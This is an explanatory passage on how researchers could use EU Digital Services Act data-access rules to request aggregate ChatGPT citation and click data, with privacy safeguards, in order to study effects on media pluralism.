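Researchers can answer most questions about how a chatbot selects information without reading users' conversations. Suppose they want to know whether an update to ChatGPT reduced the number of people it sends to news websites. This concerns media pluralism, and the DSA lists harm to media pluralism as a systemic risk. The researchers could ask OpenAI for data from the eight weeks before the update and the eight weeks after it.

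| Data | Why the researchers need it | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly number of answers with and without search, by country and broad topic | To see whether ChatGPT searched less often | No text of questions or answers |
| Number of answers citing each website, and clicks on those citations | To measure which sites lost or gained visitors | No figures for sites cited to fewer than 100 users |
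| The same figures with memory on and off, and for plans with and without ads | To see whether personalisation or advertising made a difference | The same minimum of 100 users |
| A/B test results for the update: citations, clicks and return visits | To separate the effect of the update from the effect of the news | Percentage changes only, in a secure environment |
| Definitions of each measure and a log of changes to it | To make sure that a "click" meant the same thing throughout | Confidential parts stay in the secure environment |

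The A/B results matter most. If an election took place a week after the update, clicks on news sites might rise even if the new version discouraged them. An A/B test compares users of the old and new versions over the same period, so the election can't explain a difference between the two groups.

The minimum of 100 users would hide many small publishers, and their disappearance is part of what the researchers want to study. Counting users over longer periods would help, because a local newspaper that ChatGPT cites to 30 different people each week would be missing from the weekly figures but could appear in the monthly ones.

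Researchers would also need to check OpenAI's counts, which they could do by comparing them with a panel of donated logs. If the two differed widely in how often ChatGPT cited a large newspaper, either the panel would be unrepresentative or OpenAI's count would be wrong, and the researchers could ask the regulator to find out which.

The narrow scope should help the request meet the criteria that Goanta and Iamnitchi failed to meet, because each item has a stated purpose, the period is short, and the researchers don't ask for names or conversations. OpenAI's European company is in Dublin, so Coimisiún na Meán would decide on the request, and it accepts documents only in English or Irish. In *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, Coimisiún na Meán also tells applicants to consider first whether public data would be enough. This should be easy to answer for ChatGPT, since OpenAI doesn't publish citation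 or click counts for each website.

Researchers can't tell from aggregate figures whether an answer was accurate or slanted, or what a person with different politics would have been told. To find out, they would still have to put their own questions to the chatbot. They would also need outside tests to compare it with Claude, because the right to data covers only services that the Commission has designated.

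The researchers should start those tests without waiting for the regulator's decision. An application submitted in mid-January 2027 might get an answer in May if the regulator keeps to 80 working days, and OpenAI could then ask for amendments. Meanwhile, the researchers could ask ChatGPT the same few hundred questions every week and record how it behaved before and after each update. That record would help them choose which update to ask OpenAI about.
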